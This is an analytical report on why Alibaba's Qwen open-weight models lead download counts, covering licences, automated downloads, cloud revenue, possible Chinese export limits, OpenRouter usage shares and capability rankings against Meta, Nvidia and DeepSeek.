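Meta's Llama models have always had custom licences. The Llama 3.1 licence requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Very few companies are that large, but anyone who publishes a derivative must begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". Apache 2.0 has no such naming rule, which makes it easier for developers to sell fine-tuned models under their own brands.

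Alibaba's flagship now has stricter terms for large companies than Llama in some respects, because its limits apply at much lower thresholds. Alibaba went further in November 2026 and kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, Stan reported. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported at the time that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases. So far the tighter terms mostly affect models that few people download.

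### Do range, pace and licences explain the lead?

theCUBE Research argues that Qwen's range of sizes, steady releases and generally permissive licences reinforce one another. More sizes attract more developers, who publish more fine-tunes and quantized copies, which make the models easier for the next group of developers to use. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of what happened. Nobody has run an experiment in which a lab changed its licence or its range and left everything else the same. Comparing Qwen with other companies is the closest available test.

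The range of model sizes alone can't explain Qwen's lead. Google's downloads come almost entirely from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and its Gemma models fit on ordinary computers, but Google has only a fifth of Qwen's downloads in Hugging Face's count. That count may leave out older Google models such as BERT. Adding them would raise Google's total mainly because of software written years ago, so it wouldn't show that developers choose Gemma as often as Qwen. According to The AI Wire, the Chinese company Tencent also covers the full range of sizes.

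The number of releases explains even less of Qwen's lead. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new open models in the first part of 2026. Many of these may be versions of other developers' models meant to demonstrate the companies' chips, but they still show that publishing many models isn't enough. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent also released far more models in 2025 than before, according to Hugging Face's spring report, and none of them caught up with Qwen.

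Alibaba's own figures also weaken the argument that the pace of releases explains the growth in downloads. It had over 200 open Qwen models in April 2025, nearly 400 in January 2026 and over 460 in August, which is about 22 new models a month in the first period and about 9 a month in the second. Downloads still grew quickly in 2026, so a higher rate of release can't account for that growth. The figures are rounded, and the January one covers only Hugging Face, but the August one includes a second site, which should have made the later rate look higher. Regular releases may still keep developers interested.

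The licence figures of 81% and 29% are for models above 20 billion parameters, but most of Qwen's downloads are of smaller models, so the gap provides little information about the models that produced Qwen's lead. Z.ai's models were all under the MIT licence in July 2025, according to Willison, but Z.ai had far fewer downloads than Qwen. Llama led the ATOM count until September 2025 despite its custom licence.

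Many companies won't build on a model with unusual licence terms, so Alibaba would probably have lost some users without Apache 2.0. But the licence doesn't give those companies a reason to prefer Qwen to another model that also has it. Spokes Wiki describes Google's Gemma 4 models as permissively licensed too. Google now offers small models on similar terms, so the next few years may provide a better test of how much the licence matters.

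### Quality, defaults and automated downloads

Interconnects argues that developers choose Chinese models mainly because they are the most capable open models available, and that licences, sizes and documentation come second. Its evidence is a ranking of the best models on an index of benchmarks. The ranking is little evidence of whether Qwen's models with 1 or 4 billion parameters are better than others of the same size, and that comparison matters more for Qwen's downloads.

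Quality at small sizes probably helped Qwen win its first users. The Qwen3.5 models had well above the typical number of downloads for leading models in every size class that Lambert and Brand listed, which would be hard to achieve with poor models. But quality is probably not the main reason people keep downloading Qwen models, because many users seem not to move to better ones as they appear. Qwen3-0.6B probably had around 49 million downloads in the 30 days before 9 July 2026, while Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and almost seven times as large, had only about 18 million in total by mid-June.

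A simpler reason for the old model's popularity is that programmers put it into their software and left it there, as happened with OPT-125M in vLLM's automated tests. Tutorials can have the same effect, because readers copy the model name along with the example code.

Ease of access may matter as much as the licence. Meta requires people to log in and accept its terms before they can download Llama models from the Hub, and Google did the same for older Gemma models. Anyone can download Qwen3-0.6B without an account, and so can a newly started test server. A programmer who wants an example that works for every reader has a good reason to use Qwen, even if another model gives slightly better answers.

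Researchers may also account for many downloads. A team testing a new training method often needs base models in several sizes, which Qwen provides, to see whether the method still works on larger models. One such project might load the same model hundreds of times and publish dozens of adapters, which would fit Qwen's large lead in adapters. This is only a guess, because no public count separates researchers from companies and hobbyists.

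The evidence for automated downloads is better. The once-a-day count by Longpre and colleagues suggests that repeated downloads raised Qwen's total more than most other developers' totals, at least until August 2025.

A small model that is good, free to use and easy to download is a natural choice for an example or a test, and software then keeps downloading it for years. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that developers keep comparing the latest models and choosing Qwen each time. It also means that a rival with an equally good model would need a long time to catch up in downloads.

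### The American releases of August 2026

Two American companies released models in August 2026 that match Qwen on several of these points. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, four days before Qwen3.8-27B came out. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a group of models designed to run on a laptop. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay the same day criticising American "restrictions" that he said benefit "foreign labs".

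Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30B model that Meta distilled from a larger model, Muse, by training it to imitate that model. It accepts text and images, and Meta intended it for work such as coding and analysing private documents on a user's own computer. Popular programs, including llama.cpp and vLLM, supported it from the day of its release.

Meta also abandoned its custom licence and released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-source organisation OpenUK, welcomed the lack of commercial restrictions. Brock pointed out that Muse Glimmer still isn't fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training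 data and code.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning a day later. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and Nvidia published its training data and recipes along with the weights, according to Campus Technology's *Nvidia Releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Open AI Model* (2026). In that respect it is more open than Qwen. Nvidia designed it for the many routine steps in an AI agent's work, where speed matters more than the best possible answer. Nvidia offers it on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, which Alibaba backs.

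Nemotron is much faster than similar Qwen models. On Artificial Analysis's set of tests, it took about half a minute per task, compared with about 3.5 minutes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has almost the same size and design, and 5.8 minutes for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Artificial Analysis measured Nemotron's speed on a server set up before the public release, so ordinary users may get different results.

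Neither model has come close to Qwen's download numbers. After nearly 16 weeks, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million, according to Hugging Face's autumn report. Qwen3.5-4B reached 2.4 million in its first 30 days, though it is smaller and therefore easier to run.

Muse Glimmer has added little to Meta's total either. Meta averaged 32 million downloads a month from January to July. If that rate continued, its older models had nearly 120 million downloads in the same 16 weeks, almost a hundred times as many as Muse Glimmer. Meta's downloads, like Qwen's, depend heavily on models that programmers adopted some time ago.

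The low figures don't mean the two models have failed, because no model from 2026 was among the Hub's 25 most downloaded by late summer, and people may be using quantized copies from other accounts. Qwen3.8-27B would be a fairer comparison, since it is nearly the same size as Muse Glimmer and came out the same week. It became the most-liked model on the Hub on 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026), but likes are a poor guide to downloads.

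Since 4 December, Muse Glimmer and Nemotron have also competed with Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is about the same size. Hugging Face staff welcomed that model on its release day too, in *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026). The main software tools now promptly support new models from all three companies, so this support gives Alibaba little advantage. But Alibaba's older models are already part of a great deal of software, and Meta and Nvidia can't quickly match that with a new release.

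## How Alibaba distributes Qwen and earns money from it

Alibaba earns nothing when someone downloads a Qwen model. It makes money by renting out computers and charging for models it runs on its own servers, so the free models earn money only if they bring in customers for those services. Alibaba's cloud business grew quickly in 2026, but its results don't show how much of that growth came from people who first used Qwen for free.

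### From free weights to cloud revenue

Qwen's free weights attract developers, who learn how the models behave and build software around them. Some later need more computing power than they own, or a stronger model than they can run, and rent it from Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba can spend that revenue on training new models. eWeek calls the free Qwen3.8-27B a "frictionless entry point" to the company's paid services. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has argued that stronger hosted models make its other products more attractive to customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*.

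The invented delivery company loads Qwen3.5-4B 4,700 times a month. The Hub counts 4,700 downloads whether the company rents its servers from Alibaba Cloud or from Amazon, but Alibaba earns money only if the company rents them from Alibaba Cloud.

Suppose the company now wants an assistant that can deal with a whole complaint, from reading the message to arranging a refund, and the small model isn't good enough. Qwen3.8-Max is far too large for the company to run itself, so it pays for Alibaba's hosted version. That costs $2 per million tokens sent and $6 per million received. If the company sends 500 million tokens a month and receives 100 million, the bill is:

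500 × $2 + 100 × $6 = $1,600

The company then shuts down its old service, and the 4,700 monthly downloads stop. Alibaba has gained a paying customer, but Qwen's download count grows more slowly.

Many developers never pay Alibaba. The online shop's email sorter runs on an ordinary graphics card, so its developer has no reason to rent anything. Others outgrow their small model and choose a competitor's hosted one. Alibaba's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and most programs for running open models, so a developer can move from her own server to Alibaba's, or leave Alibaba's, by changing little more than the address and a setting or two.

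Alibaba has some advantage over other companies that host its models, because it can design its chips, servers and models to work together. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, made a similar argument about his own company, saying that outside hosts couldn't match its costs even with the same weights. 虎嗅's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), which cites the notes, adds that DeepSeek's August price rise gave those hosts more room to make a profit.

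Zhipu provides better evidence that people will pay for a model they could download for free. It releases its flagship GLM models under the MIT licence, yet when it raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, API use grew by 400%, 虎嗅 reported. The models also improved and demand for coding tools was rising, so the free weights may not have caused the growth, but they didn't prevent it.

### Where developers can get Qwen

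Alibaba distributes Qwen in several ways, and the ones that bring in money add little or nothing to download counts.

| Channel | What the user gets | How Alibaba can earn money | Effect on download counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Hub | Weights | Only if the user later buys a service | Adds to the Hub's count |
| ModelScope | Weights | Only if the user later buys a service | Probably adds to Alibaba's total, but not to the Hub's |
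| Alibaba Cloud's hosted models | Answers through an API | Charges per token | None |
| Other companies' clouds | Answers through an API, or a rented server | Usually nothing; some licences require an agreement | Only when a server fetches the weights |

Alibaba also uses the free channels to advertise its paid service. On the Hub page for the downloadable Qwen3.8 flagship, the Qwen team recommends using the model through an API and directs readers who don't want to maintain servers to Qwen Cloud, Alibaba's hosted service. The hosted version has built-in tools and can answer without first writing out its reasoning, while the downloadable version has to reason before every answer, which uses more tokens and takes longer.

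Few people download a model this large, even though it is free. At one point its page showed 978 downloads in a month, compared with millions for popular small Qwen models. Most developers who want to use the flagship will have to pay someone else to run it.

Companies other than Alibaba can also host Qwen. Amazon added Qwen3 models to Bedrock, its hosted-model service, in September 2025. Smaller companies such as Together, Fireworks and China's SiliconFlow make much of their money by running open models for others. Most Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 license, which lets hosts do this without paying Alibaba. A host can serve thousands of customers from one download, so this use hardly affects Qwen's download count.

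Alibaba also sells Qwen inside finished products such as QwenWork, an AI agent for office work that it connects to its workplace app, DingTalk. These products help Alibaba reach customers who wouldn't visit a model-sharing site.

### Southeast Asia and Africa

In the Bloomberg story about the 3 billion downloads, Rai wrote that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa, which gives it "a reach that many rivals lack". She didn't name any customers, data centres or government projects there. TNW repeated the point without adding details.

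The claim is plausible for Southeast Asia. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, so it can sell hosted models to companies that want their data kept nearby. Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, based a version of its regional language model, Sea-Lion, on Qwen in late 2025. That shows official interest in Qwen, but a government can build on free weights without buying cloud services. Language coverage probably helps in both regions, as Qwen's GitHub page lists support for 201 languages and dialects.

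Rai's sentence alone is weak evidence about Africa, because it could describe either a few large contracts or a service that businesses across the continent use.

Rai describes cloud distribution as part of a cycle in which more users lead to more derivatives and more downloads. But she gives no download figures for either region, and a bank in Jakarta that uses Qwen through Alibaba's API doesn't download anything. Cloud sales could raise the count indirectly, for example if the bank's programmers also tried a small model on their laptops, or lower it, as in the delivery company's case. Even if Qwen is widely used in these markets, that use may therefore explain little of the 3 billion.

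Alibaba may also build less abroad than it had planned. In November Wu said that changes in governments' policies on computing power would affect the company's long-term plans for data centres in China and elsewhere, and that Alibaba might reduce its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. His comments appear in 饶's account of the September-quarter results, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

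### What the 2026 results show

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew faster in each quarter it reported in 2026. The profit figures below are adjusted EBITA, which leaves out interest, tax, share-based pay and some other costs. "AI Labs" means AI Labs and Applications, the part of Alibaba that develops Qwen and runs its apps. All amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Quarter ending | Cloud revenue growth on a year earlier | Revenue from AI-related products | Cloud profit | AI Labs profit |
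|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 36% | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | 40% (outside customers only) | 9.0 | – | – |
| June 2026 | 45% | 12.4 | 5.6 | −13.9 |
| September 2026 | 53% | 17.9 | 8.8 | −10.5 |

The March figure for AI products comes from 羊城派's *阿里千问下载量跃居全球第一，超越谷歌和Meta* (2026), and the September figures come from 饶. The other figures are Alibaba's own. Since June the cloud figures have included T-Head, Alibaba's chip business, so the quarters aren't perfectly comparable.

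Revenue from AI-related products doubled in six months, to about $2.7 billion a quarter. Cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the September quarter, faster than total cloud revenue, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. The increase therefore didn't come only from Alibaba's own businesses using more computing power.

None of these figures is revenue from Qwen, which Alibaba's June filing does not report separately. The AI Labs segment had revenue of 3.3 billion yuan that quarter, but that includes consumer and office apps. Fees for Qwen models hosted on Alibaba Cloud probably appear in the cloud segment instead, along with server rentals and many other services.

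Some of Alibaba's AI revenue is unrelated to Qwen, because customers can rent its chips to train or run any model. *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) reports that Alibaba attributes cloud demand to AI labs that train and run models, and to customers in industries such as cars, finance and biotechnology. 饶 takes this to mean that demand is spreading from model makers to other industries. If that is right, some of Alibaba's AI revenue comes from companies whose models compete with Qwen.

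Qwen's downloads and Alibaba's AI revenue both grew quickly in 2026, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Demand for AI computing was rising anyway, and Alibaba already led the Chinese market, with 38.1% of AI cloud spending in 2025 according to the research firm Omdia, which Alibaba cites. Free models may have helped it attract customers, but its results can't show how many. Alibaba could provide much better evidence by reporting revenue from hosted Qwen models separately, including the share from customers who had used the free weights first.

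Alibaba's cloud business also doesn't yet earn enough to pay for AI Labs. Together, the two segments lost about 8.2 billion yuan in the June quarter and 1.7 billion in the September quarter. Alibaba attributed part of the year-over-year increase in AI Labs' losses to the cost of running the Qwen app, so the losses don't come only from training open models.

Those losses don't include most of what Alibaba spends on data centres and chips. Its capital spending was 118 billion yuan over the two quarters, and in the September quarter it spent 34.5 billion yuan more in cash than it took in. Online shopping made up some of the difference, with an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan that quarter. In August, the month of the 3 billion claim, Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and said it would spend all of it on AI.

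The trend favours Alibaba, and the combined loss could soon become a profit. Wu expects that in the second half of 2028 the company will stop spending more cash than it takes in. He has also kept a target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. At September's rate the whole cloud business would bring in about $36 billion a year, so revenue would have to nearly triple. For 2027 Wu forecast slower growth of 30% to 45%, because of new export controls on computing power and uncertain supplies.

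### Closed models and charges for large users

Alibaba can keep more of the revenue from a model by not releasing its weights. Jordamøn (2026) traces this practice to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. In spring 2026, Alibaba released three closed models within three days: an image generator; Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media; and Qwen3.6-Plus, which is designed for agents. Jordamøn saw these releases as part of a pattern that was replacing Alibaba's open-weight tradition.

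That looked less certain in August, when Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time. It then kept Qwen4-Max's weights private, as it had with earlier Max models. Even so, the delivery company's monthly bill would fall from $1,600 to $1,200 at Qwen4-Max's prices. Competition from other companies' models probably limits what Alibaba can charge, even for models that only it can host.

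Alibaba tried to keep the weights of its Qwen3.8 flagship open while charging large users. According to 羊城派, Reuters reported on 7 August that Alibaba planned to ask these users for a share of their revenue. Under the licence, this applies to companies that host the model for others or sell an "AI work assistant", mainly a tool for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. Companies that use the model internally are exempt, as are narrower products such as translation tools.

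The $50 million threshold appears to apply to all of a company's revenue, including what it earns without Qwen. 虎嗅 reports that the total also includes affiliates' revenue, and eWeek describes it as aggregate revenue over any 12 consecutive months. If so, a large cloud company already above the threshold needs an agreement before it earns anything from Qwen, while a startup that earns $49 million a year entirely from hosting the model owes Alibaba nothing.

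Alibaba then tightened the terms for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released on 26 August. It dropped the threshold, so any company in either business needs permission before using the model commercially. An older Qwen licence, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, also requires permission for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Alibaba later moved many models to the Apache 2.0 licence to attract more developers.

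eWeek argues that Alibaba's licence "ensures that any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll". This is too strong. A successful airline or hospital can use the flagship internally for free, and a company that does fall under the terms can choose a rival model with an MIT licence.

The threshold affects very few companies. SiliconFlow, which 虎嗅 describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the terms mainly apply to large cloud companies such as ByteDance's Volcano Engine and Baidu. At the end of August, 虎嗅 concluded that the new licences had given model makers a chance to negotiate but hadn't yet produced significant revenue.

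Moonshot had made more progress with a similar licence. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Moonshot was reportedly asking for up to 30% of what hosts earned from its K3 model. If a rival cloud made $100 million a year from Qwen3.8-Max, a 30% share would bring Alibaba $30 million. That is about 1% of what Alibaba earned from AI-related products in the September quarter alone, so its own cloud is likely to remain far more important than licence fees.

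### Possible Chinese limits on overseas access

The Chinese government could also restrict how Alibaba distributes Qwen abroad. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced AI models. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) says the Ministry of Commerce organised the talks, which also covered unreleased models. Reuters relied on three people who weren't authorised to speak publicly, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026).

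Chinese officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to the pressure for tighter rules.

In mid-August, TNW reported that Beijing was still considering the limits. Alibaba has continued to publish weights since then, most recently for Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, so Beijing had evidently not stopped all open releases by that date. Official pressure may have led Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed, but the company also had a commercial reason to do so, and it had kept earlier Max models closed before the talks.

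A new rule could stop Alibaba from publishing future weights and cut off foreign customers from its hosted models. Access to a hosted model can end quickly. Rai reported that the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and users abroad had no copy to fall back on.

Weights that Alibaba has already published are much harder to withdraw. Developers around the world have copies on their own machines, and even a clear legal ban wouldn't delete them. Apache 2.0 also grants its rights irrevocably to anyone who follows its conditions. Custom licences may leave more room for legal disputes. The older Qwen licence, for example, requires users to comply with export controls, including China's.

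Beijing could order Alibaba to delete its own repositories from the Hub. Software that requests Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B by name would then fail unless it had a saved copy, and its developer would have to find the model elsewhere, perhaps in Unsloth's account. The disruption would be large but brief. The deletion would also stop new downloads from adding to Alibaba's count, even if people used the models as much as before.

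TNW calls Beijing's limits a bigger threat to Qwen than American competition, because they would end the wide distribution that produces its download numbers. That would be true of a ban on all new open releases, though the effect might take years to appear because so many downloads are of old models. A ban on only the most advanced models would have little effect on downloads, which are mostly of small models. That ban would do more harm to Alibaba's overseas cloud business, which needs strong hosted models to sell.

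## What usage data show beyond downloads

Qwen leads in downloads and derivatives but has a much smaller share of the traffic that outsiders can observe. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Qwen received 4.7% of requests in one week of October 2026, while DeepSeek received 26.5%. Qwen's share on OpenRouter is a poor estimate of its total use because the service misses most of the places where people are likely to use it.

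### Why downloads and use diverge

Suppose a bank downloads Qwen3.8-27B once, copies the files to ten servers and lets its staff ask 50,000 questions a day. The servers answer about 18 million questions in a year, but the Hub's count goes up by only one or two. By contrast, the invented delivery company's automatic tests add 1,100 downloads a month without serving any customers. Lambert and Brand also warn that download counts can understate use in large installations, and they add that cloud services may keep their own copies of a model's weights.

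The Hub doesn't record requests to hosted models. Most of the companies that handle these requests publish very little usage data, though OpenRouter is an exception.

### Qwen's share of traffic on OpenRouter

A developer sends OpenRouter a request naming a model, and OpenRouter forwards it to a company that hosts that model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter had over 5 million developers and more than 300 models by December 2025. OpenRouter ranks individual models by tokens, counting both the text sent and the text returned, and the companies that make them by number of requests.

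In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, just before Alibaba's announcement, OpenRouter handled 69 trillion tokens. Chinese models accounted for 34.25 trillion, or about half, according to *中国AI大模型调用量连续十五周领跑* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. That is a minimum, because the newspaper counted only the Chinese models on OpenRouter's leaderboard. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* covers the top 20 models and gives 39.2 trillion, or 57% of the total.

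Neither article mentions a Qwen model. Ten of the top 20 were Chinese, and DoNews names eight of them: two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and one model each from Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Ant Group. The first four had 28.15 trillion tokens, and the other four ranked too low for the newspaper's list. That leaves the two unnamed models with

34.25 − 28.15 = 6.1 trillion tokens

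Even if both were Qwen models, they accounted for less than 9% of OpenRouter's traffic. Some of the 13 trillion tokens that went to models outside the top 20 may have gone to other Qwen models.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed no Qwen model in the top ten by tokens in early September. In the week beginning 19 October, Qwen ranked sixth with 4.7% of requests, behind DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Anthropic. 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026) reported that Qwen was still sixth in the week ending 6 December, again with no model in the top ten by tokens. DeepSeek had 30.6% of requests that week. Z.ai, Qwen and one other Chinese company together had 13.3%, and Qwen had less than 6.7% because it was behind Z.ai.

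These totals include closed models, which nobody can download. Without the requests to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models on OpenRouter are mostly closed, Qwen's October share rises to about 8%. Its share of downloads in the ATOM count was 46% by March.

The ranking by tokens also depends on the kind of work people do. In the December week, the average request used nearly 29,000 tokens (235 trillion tokens divided by 8.16 billion requests). Coding agents account for many of the long requests, since they may send whole files and a record of their earlier steps each time. The online shop's email sorter reads only a few hundred tokens at a time, so it would need about a hundred requests to use as many tokens as one average request on OpenRouter. If people mainly use Qwen for short tasks, it will rank lower by tokens than by requests. Price also affects the ranking. Two of the ten most-used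 models in the October week were free versions.

DeepSeek also led Qwen on OpenRouter in earlier months. Lambert and Brand's data cover the ten most-used open models in each month. DeepSeek had 75.6% of those models' tokens in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026, ahead of Xiaomi's 27.2%. Counting only ten models may understate Qwen's share, because many moderately popular Qwen models could together handle a lot of traffic without any of them making the list. But OpenRouter's ranking by requests adds up all of a company's models, and Qwen is only sixth there.

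Lambert and Brand say that all the available data on use correlate strongly with downloads. This seems right for countries, since Chinese models lead in both, but it's doubtful for companies. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached its 27.2% within about a month of its release, yet Lambert and Brand note that its downloads showed no similar jump. Qwen has the opposite pattern, with high downloads but not correspondingly high use.

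### Whose use OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's data cover only the requests that pass through it. They exclude AI companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, models on customers' own machines and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*. For Qwen, this leaves out use through Alibaba's cloud, the Qwen app and Amazon's Bedrock, as well as on companies' own servers and laptops running GGUF copies. If a company fine-tunes Qwen and offers the result under its own name, that traffic probably doesn't count as Qwen's either.

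These gaps probably hide more of Qwen's use than of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 284 billion parameters, so most developers who want it have to use a hosting service. Someone who needs a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model can run it on one graphics card and has little reason to pay a host. But DeepSeek has its own API and app, which OpenRouter also leaves out, and nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two companies' hidden traffic.

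OpenRouter's users also change models quickly, so Qwen's sixth place could soon change. The investor Tunguz says the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, before new releases from Xiaomi, Qwen, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the shares again. In late November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine. A year later, six of the nine were Chinese, and weekly traffic had grown from about 7 trillion tokens to 210 trillion.

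### Companies that run Qwen

Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, an American platform for hosting websites and apps, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The figure combines open models from all companies, so it doesn't show Qwen's share, and it covers only Vercel's customers. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten most-used models in August had open weights, according to Mozilla.

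Some companies say openly that they use Qwen. The best-known is Airbnb, whose chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen because the model was good, fast and cheap. The agent also used other companies' models.

龙 also cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS, which describes a large global bank that runs Qwen on its own machines to offset the cost of more expensive models such as Claude. In this practice, which UBS calls model routing, a program sends difficult reasoning and important code to an expensive model and everything else to a cheaper one. UBS found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, so more of them may adopt the practice.

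Neither public measure captures use like the bank's installation, which may have needed only one download and sends nothing through OpenRouter. Such cases show that large companies trust Qwen with real work, but they can't be added up into a market share, because companies rarely disclose how many requests each model handles and nobody has a list of the companies that tried Qwen and dropped it.

Many downloads probably lead only to a trial. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production (regular use in a working product) 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of tools for running the models rather than to the models' quality. The survey doesn't separate Qwen from other open models.

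### American models built on Chinese ones

Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 derive from Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as reported by 华尔街见闻. This suggests that Chinese models have become a common starting point for American companies.

Hugging Face counts a model as derived whether an American company fine-tuned it or only quantized it, converted it to another format or adapted it to its own chips. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in this period and released no original base model of that size. The converted copies show that AMD wants its chips to run these models well, which is a sign of demand, but AMD hasn't built new models with them.

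American companies also released few large open models of their own, so the copies easily outnumbered them. In five of the seven months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters. In the other two months, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion.

Hugging Face's finding is about Chinese models in general, and 华尔街见闻 doesn't report Qwen's share. Qwen faces its strongest Chinese competition among models above 100 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had far more downloads than Qwen among the very largest. Interconnects doesn't say which Chinese model Cursor used for its coding model, Composer. This evidence supports a claim about China's influence better than one about Alibaba's.

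### Popularity and capability

Alibaba's Qwen family is first in downloads, but its best models rank well below first place in independent tests of capability. Fortune based its description of the family as "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model" on the 3 billion downloads.

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks into an index. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* that none of the index's top ten models was Chinese on 30 November 2026. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 11th, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, so every Qwen model on the index ranked lower. The index may list one model several times at different settings, so Kimi K3.1 Pro could rank somewhat higher among distinct models.

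In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, ahead of any Qwen model. Epoch AI, a research group that has its own index, puts the average gap between the best open and closed models since January at four months.

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 on 19 July, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Tunguz. Alibaba claimed that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better. The top four models in the Artificial Analysis ranking for 1 September, as listed by Mozilla, were all closed. Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max by then, so the model could have ranked fifth at best.

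The test is slightly unfair to Alibaba because its competitors had six weeks after the preview to release something better. The scores were also close, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Qwen3.8 may have briefly been near second place in July, but the September ranking contradicts Alibaba's claim.

Price is a likelier explanation than capability for DeepSeek's success on OpenRouter. By late November a single DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, was handling 100 trillion tokens a week, nearly 40% of OpenRouter's traffic, although Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above it on the index. Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, released on 31 July, cost about $0.03 per test task, a hundredth of what Claude Fable 5 cost. The ranking is different for difficult work such as writing code, which accounts for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter. Non-Chinese models took seven of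 the top ten places by spending on that task.

These rankings compare the companies' strongest models, so a developer who wants a small one may still have good reason to choose Qwen.

### How long the lead could last

At the start of 2026, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that Qwen's advantage "will take year(s) to unwind", and so far he has been right. From January to July, Qwen had about five times as many Hub downloads as Google, and developers were still publishing new Qwen derivatives at about the same rate in the autumn.

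Llama, the default open model before Qwen, kept its lead in downloads after it had lost ground on other measures. On OpenRouter, it had 37.4% of tokens among the leading open models in January 2025. By August its share was recorded as zero because no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, although some people were still using it. Meta's share of new derivatives fell more slowly, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. At the end of 2025 the Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models, although Meta had stopped updating them.

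The effort of switching models explains most of this difference. On OpenRouter, a developer can replace one model with another by changing a name in her code, and may need only an afternoon to check the results. Switching is harder for the developer of the email sorter because her adapter works only with the Qwen model she trained it on. She can train a new adapter on the same sorted emails, but then has to check that the new sorter doesn't file complaints as routine questions, which might take a day or two. A company with fifty fine-tuned models and strict testing rules could need months, and would want a clear improvement in return.

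Researchers have a different reason to keep using Qwen2.5. If they have published results on it, they need the same model to make a fair comparison. Automatic tests may never need a newer model, because a better one doesn't make the tests more useful.

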